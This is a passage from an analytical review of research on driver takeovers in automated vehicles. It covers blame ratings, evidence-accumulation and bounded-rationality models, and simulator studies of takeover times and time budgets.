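Hank received 13 or 14 points more blame for a wrong override than for a missed intervention. This does not necessarily give drivers a reason to leave the car alone, because the two stories differ in more than whether he acted. The brakes fail only in the missed intervention, and people may have treated that as an excuse. In the wrong override, Hank steers into a pedestrian for no apparent reason, whereas a real driver who takes over wrongly is usually trying to avoid something. People also blamed a driver in an ordinary car 9 points more for swerving into the pedestrian than for failing to swerve away, so a large part of the difference has nothing to do with automation.

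More importantly, the ratings apply only to crashes in which somebody has died. A driver deciding what to do must also consider how likely a crash is with each option.

Suppose a driver cares only about blame and believes there is a probability *p* that the car is about to hit someone. As in the stories, taking over is certain to prevent a death if the car is wrong and to cause one if the car is right. With the September ratings, the expected blame is 73*p* for waiting and 87(1 − *p*) for taking over, which are equal when *p* is about 54%. A driver who wanted only to prevent deaths would take over whenever *p* was above 50%. Fear of blame would therefore change the decision only when *p* was between 50% and about 54%.

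On a real road, a needless takeover is much less likely to kill someone, especially if the driver only brakes. If one needless takeover in ten caused a fatal crash (an illustrative figure), a driver who feared blame should take over once *p* passed about 11%, and one who wanted only to prevent deaths should take over at about 9%. In the broken-down van example, both drivers should brake even if they think the car will probably cope.

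The driver may instead care about their share of the blame, for example because they expect a court to divide the damages. Hank received 56% of the blame points given to him and the car after the missed intervention, and 84% after the wrong override. In the all-or-nothing case, a driver who wanted to minimise this share would wait to override until they were about 60% sure that the car was wrong.

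These experiments show only how participants rated blame. Any conclusion about how drivers behave is inference, and it assumes that drivers can predict how others would judge them and that they weigh blame like any other consequence. None of the participants was driving, and the researchers didn't test whether the prospect of blame changes what people do.

The experiments also leave out an important case, in which a driver is right to take over but does it badly, for example by swerving around the van and hitting a motorcyclist. If people blamed this driver as much as they blamed Hank for the wrong override, drivers would have less reason to take over, particularly if they doubted their own skill. If people gave the driver credit for trying, fear of blame would encourage drivers to take over.

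When the car is driving and the human is supposed to correct it, the human gets most of the blame for failing to. If people act to avoid blame, this should encourage the driver to intervene. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that people will learn not to correct a machine's mistakes, so that the machine gets the blame, but their example is a car that overrides its human driver. In that case, the human receives little blame for the machine's mistake.

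### How responsible drivers feel

The driver's own feeling of responsibility may matter more in the moment than other people's judgements. Psychologists call the feeling of starting and controlling an action the sense of agency. Earlier research cited in Suryana's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, found that this feeling tends to weaken as automation increases. People who don't feel that they caused something are also less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. A driver who felt like a passenger might therefore be slow to step in.

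*Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 33 people experienced transfers of control between themselves and a Level 3 car. The researchers examined how these transfers affected sense of agency, perceived danger, trust, and agreement with the car's decisions to hand over control. Because the study treats agency as a result of the transfer, it does not address whether a weak sense of agency makes drivers wait.

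Suryana offers more evidence about responsibility, though all of it concerns Level 2. One chapter analyses interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which was then available only in North America. Nineteen said they accepted responsibility for the car. One said, "I'm completely responsible for it", and that blaming Autopilot in court would fail. But some drivers said they relaxed as they came to trust the car. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, and several said they were less ready to intervene with Autopilot on motorways than with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less.

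These drivers already knew that they were responsible, so a reminder would not have informed them. Their readiness to act seemed to depend more on whether they expected the car to make a mistake. They were volunteers from online Tesla groups who described their own behaviour, so the interviews can't show how common such relaxation is or whether it delayed any takeovers.

Another chapter reports a simulator experiment that Suryana and colleagues ran with 24 people between December 2023 and April 2024. The participants wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a rural road. They could steer but not brake. In every automated drive, the automation failed without alerting the driver, and the car began to steer into a motorcyclist. The researchers had told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they remained responsible for safety.

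The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering. Under traded control, the automation switched off for a second if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel together, and each sensed the other's force. Participants felt more in control under shared control, by about one point on a ten-point scale. They also reacted faster, perhaps because shared steering makes it easier to step in, but their feeling of responsibility did not reliably differ between the two conditions.

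Participants said they felt more responsible when overtaking, when they distrusted the car, and when they thought about their legal or moral accountability. They felt less responsible on straight, quiet roads, or when they believed the car would complete a manoeuvre without them. Some also felt less responsible when the automation pushed the wheel against them. They gave their ratings after each drive, so having to rescue the car may have made them feel responsible, rather than the other way round.

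One proposition accompanying the dissertation is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. This goes further than the evidence, since participants also mentioned accountability and their duty to supervise. Keeping drivers in that state would also be a strange aim for a Level 3 car, which is meant to let them stop watching for hazards. In *Who's in charge?* (2020), a master's thesis with Volvo Cars on Level 2 and Level 4 automation, Erhardsson and Lidander likewise found that drivers' feelings of responsibility depended on the driving environment, trust, experience and control. They concluded that a display symbol was not enough to tell drivers what they were responsible for.

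### Whether the ratings apply to Level 3

These blame ratings may be a poor guide to Level 3, because participants often blamed Robyn for failing to supervise the car, which a Level 3 driver has no duty to do. Robyn's car also demanded an immediate takeover, whereas a Level 3 car should normally give the driver time to respond. Someone who understood these differences should blame a Level 3 driver less for a crash that happened while the driver was reading.

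*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control. This may be compatible with the finding by Beckers and colleagues that the driver's ability made no difference, because Zhai and colleagues varied the level of automation, while Beckers and colleagues varied the driver's state in the same kind of car. People may pay more attention to what the car allows a driver to do than to whether a particular driver could have done it in time.

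Other results suggest that drivers can still be blamed at higher levels of automation. Wotton, Bennett and colleagues, in *Attention all “drivers”*, compared crashes involving phone use, sleep, work and driving under the influence at several levels, and concluded that a driver could be to blame whatever their behaviour or the level. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a self-driving ambulance that didn't require the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. Still, 21 held the crew primarily responsible for a crash in ordinary driving, and 19 for a crash on an emergency call. Firefighters may hold their own profession to an unusually strict standard, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary drivers.

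In May 2017, participants in experiments by Awad and colleagues gave 33 points to a passenger who could not override the car after it failed to swerve, and 70 to Hank when he could have overridden it. A Level 3 driver who was allowed to look away might reasonably score between the two. But people have no obvious reason to be more lenient about a wrong override, because a Level 3 driver who seizes the wheel and hits someone has still caused the crash.

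If so, Level 3 could give drivers a stronger reason to hold back. If waiting brings 33 points of blame and a wrong override brings 83, and a needless takeover is certain to kill someone, a driver who cared only about blame would wait until they were about 72% sure that the car was wrong. If one needless takeover in ten killed someone, they would wait until they were about 20% sure, compared with 9% for a driver who wanted only to prevent deaths. The effect should be strongest in a silent failure, because once the car has issued a take-over request, the driver clearly has a duty to respond and people would probably blame them more for doing nothing.

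Researchers could test this by asking people to assign blame for the same crash at Level 2 and Level 3, varying whether the driver was looking at the road. The most informative case would be a Level 3 driver who looked up, saw the van and waited, because permission to look away doesn't obviously excuse someone who had seen the danger.

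## Models of the decision to take over

In the calculations about blame, the driver weighs possible outcomes and picks the best option. Researchers have also built more detailed models. One is based on scores for what the driver stands to gain or lose. In another, signs of danger build up until the driver acts. In a third, drivers do as well as they can with imperfect perception and slow reactions. These models provide different explanations for why a driver might see the broken-down van and wait, and only some of the explanations involve drivers holding back from what they think is best.

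### Weighing gains and losses

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang and colleagues modelled a car that gives advice and leaves the decision to the driver. To learn how much people care about the outcomes, they surveyed 315 people in China about avoiding another vehicle at a junction, overtaking, and choosing a route. Each task had two possible pieces of advice and two responses. People rated every combination from −10 to 10, where the extremes stood for outcomes such as losing or saving a life. They assumed the advice was always right.

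These were the average ratings for the junction:

| | Car advises avoiding | Car advises not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

Real advice is sometimes wrong, so the model weights the ratings by the car's accuracy. Actual Achieved Gain (AAG) is the value of the choices a driver made:

AAG = Σ [*p* × PG + (1 − *p*) × PG′]

Here *p* is the probability that the advice is right. PG, the perceived gain, is the rating for the driver's decision if the advice is right, and PG′ is the rating for the same decision if the advice is wrong. Both depend on the driver's decision, *D*, and the vehicle's advice, *V*. The Σ adds up the results for every decision, from *n* = 1 to *N*.

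Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG) is the highest value that this sum could have reached:

OPG = max Σ [*p* × PG + (1 − *p*) × PG′]

The published formula takes the maximum over both *D* and *V*. Drivers can't choose the car's advice, so it makes sense to compare their decisions with the best decision given that advice.

Suppose the car is 90% accurate and advises that nothing needs to be avoided. A driver who follows the advice scores 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.10. A driver who avoids anyway scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57, or about 0.78. If this second driver's values match the average ratings, avoiding was too cautious by their own standards, because it scores 1.3 points less than following the advice.

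Holding back can lower a driver's score by much more. If the same car advises avoiding action, a driver who complies scores 5.04 and one who carries on scores −3.29, which is 8.3 points lower. By these ratings, a driver should take avoiding action whenever the chance of real danger is above about 21%. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the car has missed the van should therefore wait, but at one in three they should act.

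The ratings also have problems. Zhang and colleagues told respondents that the junction was the riskiest task and asked them to take this into account, so it is unsurprising that the junction received the most extreme scores. They also told respondents that a Level 3 driver still needs to pay attention to the road, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty.

For Optimal Perceived Gain, the researchers computed the best choice from respondents' ratings of separate outcomes, assuming that people multiply each rating by its probability. They did not ask respondents what a driver should do.

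The computed optimum can differ from what the driver thinks is best. For example, a driver whose employer fines them for needless braking may value braking less, so their computed optimum may be to wait. If asked what a driver should do about the van, the same person might still answer "brake". Their AAG would equal their OPG, yet they would be reluctant, because they would be holding back from their perceived optimal action.

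### Choices made in a hurry

Zhang and colleagues next tested how people choose. Their 54 participants watched a simulated drive on a monitor. The car announced an accuracy of 60%, 90% or 99%, drove for a while and then gave its advice. The picture froze until the participant pressed one of two keys. With no time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average, and their AAG was 15.4% below OPG. They followed the advice more often when the car was more accurate.

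Another 54 people had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to answer, with the accuracy fixed at 90%. The gap between AAG and OPG was 24.4% at 2.5 seconds, 38.4% at 1.5 seconds and 48.8% at 0.5 seconds. In the overtaking and route tasks, people chose the more cautious option more often when rushed. One participant said they just pressed whatever they heard.

The results for the junction are hard to reconcile. According to the average ratings, following advice that is 90% accurate is the best choice in all three tasks, so a driver's AAG can drop only if the driver follows the advice less. Zhang and colleagues report that time limits affected AAG at the junction, but also that people there followed the advice more as time got shorter. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the same people as avoiding collisions whatever the car advised.

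They also scored everyone using the survey's average ratings instead of each participant's own. Someone who cares unusually strongly about avoiding a crash would therefore look irrational for ignoring the car's advice in order to avoid one, despite choosing well by their own values.

The gap is therefore weak evidence about reluctance to take over. Participants had no wheel or pedals, and the picture had frozen, so they could not see what happened next before deciding. If anything, time pressure seems to have made them more cautious, whereas a reluctant driver lets the danger develop.

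Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve people's choices with alerts. Eight students heard three beeps before the advice every time, never, or only when the model predicted poor choices. Their AAG reached 79.0% of OPG with selective beeps, 40.5% with beeps every time, and 29.0% with none. The last figure is suspiciously low, since the earlier group reached about 51% with no beeps and only half a second to answer. In a pilot with four more people, adding a visual display to the sound in urgent cases gave 79.4%, compared with 35.0% without alerts. These samples are too small to show that the alerts work.

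### Building up evidence of danger

Evidence accumulation models predict when a driver will act and what they will choose. In these models, signs of danger add up over time, and the driver acts once the total crosses a threshold.

For a driver approaching a van, the main sign of an impending collision is looming, the growth of the van in the driver's view. Dividing the angle the van takes up by the rate at which that angle grows gives τ (tau), an estimate of the time to collision. Its inverse, 1/τ, rises as the collision gets closer.

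Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, used this equation for the accumulated evidence, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kε* − *m* + *ν*

The left side is the rate at which evidence, *A*, builds up. On the right, *ε* is unexpected looming, meaning the 1/τ the driver sees minus the 1/τ they expected. The gain, *k*, sets the weight of *ε*, *m* is all other evidence for and against braking, and *ν* is random noise. The driver brakes when *A* reaches 1.

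*ε* is smaller when the driver expects the car to cope. Even a working car gets closer to the van before it brakes, so the early approach gives this driver little reason for alarm. Evidence builds up only as the approach departs from what a working car would do. Monitoring automation may also make drivers less alert, which the model represents as a lower *k*.

In the van example, this could delay braking by about two seconds. Suppose the driver starts with no evidence at 200 metres, there is no noise, and *k* is 4.8 and *m* is 0.025, the values that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted to drivers using ordinary cruise control. A driver who expects no looming would brake after about 1.4 seconds. One who expects half of the looming, because they think the car will slow down, would brake after about 2.6 seconds. If *k* were reduced to 1.6, a driver who expects no looming would brake after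 about 3.6 seconds. The van would then be about 100 metres away, barely far enough for the car to stop at 4 m/s².

Trust could also raise the threshold, if drivers who trust the car want more evidence before they step in. Doubling the threshold would delay the first driver's braking from 1.4 to 2.5 seconds, about as long a delay as if the driver expected half of the looming. Doubling the threshold is also equivalent to halving *k*, *m* and the noise. Researchers therefore can't tell from late braking alone whether trust has raised the threshold or slowed the build-up of evidence.

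### How well accumulation models fit

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested their model in a moving simulator in October 2017, using data from 49 drivers. The drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed but doesn't react to traffic, and then with adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 automation because the driver still has to steer. The van braked six times in each drive, and the adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond the third and sixth times.

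The models correctly predicted that drivers would brake later when adaptive cruise control failed than when they used ordinary cruise control, and sooner when the van ahead slowed more sharply. But with parameter values taken from five earlier simulator studies, they predicted braking times 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer than the real ones, so Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues refitted the models to the new data.

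After refitting, the version based on expectation predicted the average braking times during failures without further adjustment. The version based on lower alertness needed a new value of *k*, but it matched the wide spread of braking times better and scored notably better on a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters. This isn't strong evidence that lower alertness caused the delay, because the researchers didn't measure alertness. Nine of the 49 drivers noticed no failure, but 27 said they first realised something was wrong because the car didn't respond as they expected, which supports the expectation version.

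These drivers had probably learned to expect trouble. They had already braked for the van during the first drive, and the van always braked on single-lane stretches. They reacted faster to the second failure than to the first. A Level 3 driver who has gone months without a failure might be much more confident that the car will cope.

*Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) describes a more direct test of trust, also with adaptive cruise control. The researchers scored each participant's trust as 2, 1 or 0 at each moment and added up the scores over a dangerous event in which the system failed. Drivers who crashed had higher totals, and drivers with higher trust braked later. But drivers who were slow to brake would also accumulate more points if the event lasted longer for them. The result is consistent with trust raising the threshold, slowing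 the build-up of evidence, or making drivers look away.

Accumulation models have also done well with real emergencies. In *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) used data from a simulator experiment on silent failures and from crashes and near-crashes in SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars. They found that models based on looming captured drivers' responses better than models based on a standard reaction time. In the SHRP 2 data, responses also depended on how far from the road ahead drivers had last been looking. These drivers were in ordinary cars, so the SHRP 2 results support the general idea of accumulation but can't show how trust in automation affects it.

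*Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to separate these effects. In a simulator, 64 drivers each received eight take-over requests 150 metres before roadworks, at either 40 or 100 km/h. They had to supervise the car throughout, as in Level 2. Half read that the system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the other half read that it had needed nine. The car behaved identically for both groups.

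In the fitted model, the threshold falls over time, so a driver needs less evidence as the situation becomes more urgent. Experienced drivers started with a threshold about 7% higher than novices did. Drivers who thought the car was reliable spent about a third of a second longer on the parts of the response that don't involve weighing evidence, such as noticing the request and moving their hands or feet.

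Sheng and colleagues decided in advance which part of the model each factor would affect. They let experience change the threshold and perceived reliability change only the reaction component, so they could not have found an effect of reliability on the threshold. Their results therefore don't show that trust slows people's reactions but leaves the threshold unchanged.

The full model predicted takeover times with an average error of 0.076 seconds, against 0.251 seconds for a version that ignored all these factors. Sheng and colleagues measured the errors on the same takeovers they had used to fit the model, which favours more complicated versions. None of the eight versions they compared allowed reliability to raise the threshold. It is reasonable to hypothesise that trust makes drivers demand more evidence, but these experiments therefore haven't isolated that effect.

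### Doing one's best with limited perception

Bounded rationality is the idea that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of their information, time and mental capacity. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) applies this idea to the first seconds after a driver takes control.

Sun and colleagues trained a simulated driver by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The driver gained points for making progress and keeping to its lane, and lost points for speeding or crashing. After 50 million training steps, it drove roughly as a fully rational driver would. They then gave it three human limitations and trained it for another 50 million steps.

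The first limitation is uncertainty about distance. The simulated driver receives the true distance to each surrounding vehicle plus a random error, which tends to be larger for vehicles further away, up to a maximum. The second is looming aversion, an extra penalty for closing in on something quickly:

*R* = −*c* × tanh(1/τ)

*R* is the penalty and *c* is how strongly the driver dislikes looming. The tanh function makes the penalty level off when 1/τ is large. The last limitation is a delay of up to 2 seconds between choosing an action and carrying it out.

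These limitations can change from moment to moment. Ten times a second, the program compares the real driver's last half-second of driving with what simulated drivers would have done under different limitations. It keeps the values that fit best and uses them to predict the next 3 seconds.

The data came from 41 people aged 20 to 35, who made 1,312 takeovers in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. They were travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks and had to slow down and change lanes. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds in advance, while the driver was watching the road, watching a video, reading a book or playing a phone game. This resembles Level 3, since people could do other things until the request.

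Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. The table shows how often each method predicted the crash in time.

| Warning before the crash | Bounded-rationality model | Rational driver | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 second | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 seconds | 58.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

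The human limitations clearly helped to predict these crashes. But the test included no safe takeovers, so it didn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm. A program that always predicted a crash would have scored 100%. The 200 cases were 57.3% of all the collisions, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the 1,312 takeovers ended without a crash. The false-alarm rate in those takeovers would largely determine whether the warnings were useful.

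Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred limitations with drivers' eye movements. When the model inferred unusually poor perception, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at some point during the same period. However, many of these matches could have happened by chance, because any overlap counted as a match and at least 35% of the recording was classed as abnormal on one measure alone. The researchers did not estimate how many matches chance would produce.

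In one crash examined closely, the driver braked about a second after the takeover request, then changed lanes and accelerated too hesitantly in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened. In the model, the hesitation resulted from worsening perception and a longer delay, so a driver can hesitate even after deciding to take over.

The simulation begins when the driver presses the brake to take control, so the model doesn't cover the decision to take over. Any prediction about a driver who is still waiting requires assuming that the same limitations apply before braking.

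### Explaining a driver who sees the van and waits

With that extension, each model offers at least one explanation for a driver who is looking at the van and hasn't yet braked.

| Model | Why the driver waits | What should make them act sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Waiting seems worth the risk, or the driver chooses badly under pressure | A greater loss from a crash, or a smaller cost of a needless takeover |
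| Evidence accumulation | The approach still looks like that of a car about to brake, or the driver wants more evidence | Less trust in the car, or a clearer departure from its usual behaviour |
| Bounded rationality | The driver misjudges the distance, isn't much alarmed by looming, or has decided but not yet moved | Better visibility, or hands and feet closer to the controls |

Evidence accumulation could explain why some drivers in the test-track experiments discussed below crashed while looking at the hazard. They may have seen it clearly but interpreted the approach as normal until it was too late. A driver in that position isn't reluctant to take over, because they don't yet think braking is necessary.

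To tell these explanations apart, researchers could measure how long drivers wait to brake after judging that a driver should. They would pause some simulated approaches to the van at different distances and ask participants what a driver should do, then let the same participants act in other approaches. They would also vary how late the car normally brakes for stationary vehicles and whether participants lose a small payment for a needless takeover.

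If expectations are the cause, people used to a car that brakes late should take longer both to judge that braking is necessary and to brake, so the interval between the two should stay much the same. If people are weighing their own gains and losses, the possible fine should delay their braking without changing their view of what a driver should do, which would be direct evidence of reluctance. If slow movement is the cause, the interval should exist even without a fine and grow when the driver has a phone to put down.

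The fine might work by raising the threshold in an accumulation model, so a longer interval wouldn't show which equation best describes the decision. But it would still distinguish drivers who hold back against their own judgement from those who haven't yet recognised the danger.

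## Simulator experiments in which the car asks the driver to take over

Researchers have mostly studied responses to take-over requests in driving simulators, where they can put dozens of people through the same emergency without hurting anyone. A slow response is weak evidence of reluctance, because the driver may still be working out what is happening. But the experiments show how much of the available time drivers use before they intervene, and the consequences of the delay.

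### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which excludes putting a hand on the wheel and usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

In the ten experiments used to estimate a sufficient time budget, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over. An earlier meta-analysis of 129 studies, published by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues in 2019, found a similar average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

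Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but some take much longer, so the average takeover time is a poor guide to how long a car should allow. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015), which gave drivers 10 seconds, half took over within 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7 seconds. A car that allowed only enough time for the average driver would leave slower drivers little or no time to avoid a hazard.

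Traffic can slow drivers more than some distractions do. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results Liang and colleagues reproduce, gave younger and older drivers 7 seconds to take over in light, medium or heavy traffic. Heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds to the average takeover time compared with light traffic, in both age groups and with or without a phone conversation. The conversation changed the average by less than 0.4 seconds, and in one comparison the drivers on the phone were slightly faster.

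A conversation leaves the eyes free, however. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, summarise the 2019 meta-analysis as showing that drivers took over sooner when they weren't holding a device or doing something visually demanding, when the situation was urgent, and when they had practised takeovers.

The form of the request makes a smaller difference. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), drivers talking on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it. Response times varied by much more than this between individual drivers.

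### How much time is enough

Drivers usually take longer to respond when they have more time. Liang et al. list several experiments that tested more than one time budget, including those by Gold et al. (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan et al. (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini et al. (2023) and Wu et al. (2024). The table gives the average takeover time for the shortest and longest budget in each.

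| Experiment | Shortest budget | Takeover time | Longest budget | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 7 s | 2.89 s |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 7.5 s | 1.91 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4 s | 2.28 s | 8 s | 2.80 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4 s | 1.75 s | 7 s | 1.79 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 s | 2.05 s | 10 s | 2.60 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 15 s | 3.08 s |

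In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the longest time budget was 12 seconds longer than the shortest, but drivers took only one second longer to respond. Waiting a little because the obstacle is still far away isn't harmful hesitation. The accumulation models described above would predict this delay, since a distant obstacle barely looms. Researchers therefore can't interpret a longer takeover time as reluctance without knowing how much time the driver had.

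In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from each recommendation to find the time left for the manoeuvre, which they call the takeover buffer. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a sufficient budget of about 8.7 seconds.

This figure depends heavily on which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten experiments behind it, the recommended budget was the longest or only one tested, so a longer one might have been better. The 15 seconds recommended by Wu and colleagues also has a large influence on the figure. Without it, the average buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

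The experimenters also had different aims. Wan and Wu (2018) wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe and found 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan (2020) asked about preference, and older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) considered 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

Because no single time budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer. They expect takeovers to improve as the budget grows, reach a peak, and then slowly get worse. They based this curve on the literature and did not fit it to data. The decline after the peak mostly represents inefficiency and annoyance, which they count as part of the outcome, so it doesn't mean that drivers with plenty of time crash more often.

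An early request could still cause a safety problem. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and decide not to respond. Someone who looks up and sees an empty road could reasonably wonder why they need to take over. If they wait until they see a reason, they lose the extra seconds that the early request was meant to provide.

A car can also adapt the time budget only for problems it has advance information about. It can't do so for a load that has just fallen from a lorry, and the 10-second rule described earlier doesn't guarantee the driver any more time in that case.

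### Why a fast takeover can still be a late intervention

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and requests a takeover 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. The obstacle is 210 metres away. If the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the deceleration needed to stop in time is

*a* = *v*² / (2*d*)

where *v* is the speed and *d* is the distance left when braking starts. The last column of the table assumes that the tyres allow 8 m/s² and that the driver brakes as hard as necessary.

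| Braking starts after | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 120 m | 3.75 m/s² | Stops |
| 5 s | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² | Stops, just |
| 5.5 s | 45 m | 10 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 6 s | 30 m | 15 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s (74 km/h) |

Braking half a second too late turns a stop into a crash at 48 km/h. In practice, the driver must start braking even earlier, because drivers and brakes take time to build up to full force. On a wet road where the tyres allowed a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the driver would have to brake within 4 seconds.

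This calculation does not use takeover time. A driver who turned the wheel slightly after 2 seconds would have a short takeover time, but would still hit the obstacle at 13 m/s if they kept going while working out what to do and braked only after 5.5 seconds. A driver who did nothing for 4 seconds and then braked firmly would need a deceleration of 5 m/s² and would stop before the obstacle.

Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, measured these two moments separately. In a moving simulator, 75 drivers rode in an automated car travelling at 70 mph on a motorway. The researchers varied what the drivers could see for 100 seconds at a time. Some had a clear view, with or without a number-repeating task. Others saw the road through a light grey haze, or saw only a grey screen, in some cases with quiz questions on it.

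The view then cleared, and a flashing yellow symbol prompted the drivers to check the road. This was an uncertainty alert, not a take-over request, so drivers still had to decide for themselves whether to intervene. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² three seconds later.

Drivers who had a clear view and no task switched off the automation after 3.70 seconds on average, compared with 4.53 seconds for those who had faced a blank grey screen. But all the groups started a clear attempt to avoid the crash at about the same time, after 4.68 to 5.10 seconds on average. Starting the avoidance manoeuvre late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time didn't.

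Sixteen of the 124 events that Louw and colleagues analysed ended in a collision. In all sixteen, the driver braked but did not steer, and began braking only after the time to collision with the car ahead had fallen below about 3.3 seconds. Some drivers who reacted just as late avoided a crash by steering, which can still work when it is too late to brake.

The experiment's design may have weakened the link between takeover time and avoidance more than a normal request would. Nothing dangerous happened for the first 3 seconds after the view cleared, so even the drivers who had seen nothing had time to look around before there was anything to avoid. If the obstacle is already there when the car makes its request, a driver who is slow to look up will probably be slow to brake too.

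In other situations, braking can still prevent a crash at an inverse time to collision of 0.3 per second. For a stationary obstacle, the deceleration needed is half the speed multiplied by the inverse time to collision. At 30 m/s and 0.3 per second, this is 4.5 m/s², which a car can easily reach on a dry road. The drivers in the experiment had less room because the car ahead was braking hard, so the gap was closing faster and faster.

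Even a driver who acts early can choose the wrong manoeuvre. Schnebelen and colleagues gave each of 118 people one critical takeover request after they had read from a screen for about six minutes. They were travelling at 110 km/h when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 8 seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane. The scenario came from an earlier study in which 59% of participants collided with another vehicle.

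By the formula above, a driver in this scenario who braked after 3 seconds would need to decelerate at only about 3.1 m/s² to stop. If the earlier study used similar distances, lack of time alone is unlikely to explain so many collisions. Drivers may have tried to change lanes and misjudged the faster cars, the first of which entered their blind spot 3 seconds after the request.

The abilities that predicted success fit this explanation. Schnebelen and colleagues' best model used test scores and driving experience to classify takeovers as successes or collisions, and was correct for about 71% of them. People were more likely to succeed if they were better at remembering locations, were better at tracking a moving target by hand, or drove more each year. Those who were better at suppressing distractions were more likely to crash, perhaps because they had concentrated harder on the reading.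 A driver who seems to hesitate before changing lanes may be struggling to remember where the other cars were.

### Takeovers that failed

To find out whether reluctance causes failed takeovers, researchers need to know why individual drivers failed. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2023) describes one attempt. In a simulator study of 216 takeovers in a Level 3 car, 18 ended in a collision. An expert driver watched the recordings and sorted the failures into five groups, in which the driver:

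- did not brake
- took over too late
- did not take over at all
- was too immersed in another activity
- had problems with the user interface.

The fourth group is distraction and the fifth is interface trouble. Neither involves a driver who sees a reason to act and holds back. The other three groups describe what the driver did or failed to do, but not why. A driver who took over too late might have been reluctant, misjudged the distance, or still been looking for the brake pedal. The groups can also overlap, because a driver immersed in a game will often take over late.

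The published summary has no group for reluctance and doesn't give the number of failures in each group, so it doesn't show how common reluctance was. At most, reluctance caused all 18 collisions, which occurred in 8% of takeovers. Drivers could also have hesitated in the other 198 takeovers without colliding.

Video alone would rarely reveal a driver's reasons. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who received a request, did not brake, and hit a pedestrian. On a recording, this could have passed for confusion or distraction. In an interview afterwards, the driver explained that they had deliberately not braked, to see whether the car would stop by itself. That choice seems to have come from curiosity rather than fear of making things worse. Researchers who want to count reluctant drivers would have to interview each driver soon after the event.

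### Attempts to improve the response

Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether drivers respond better if the car first asks them to watch the road. This monitoring request turns a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car for a few seconds, because the driver must supervise it but need not take over.

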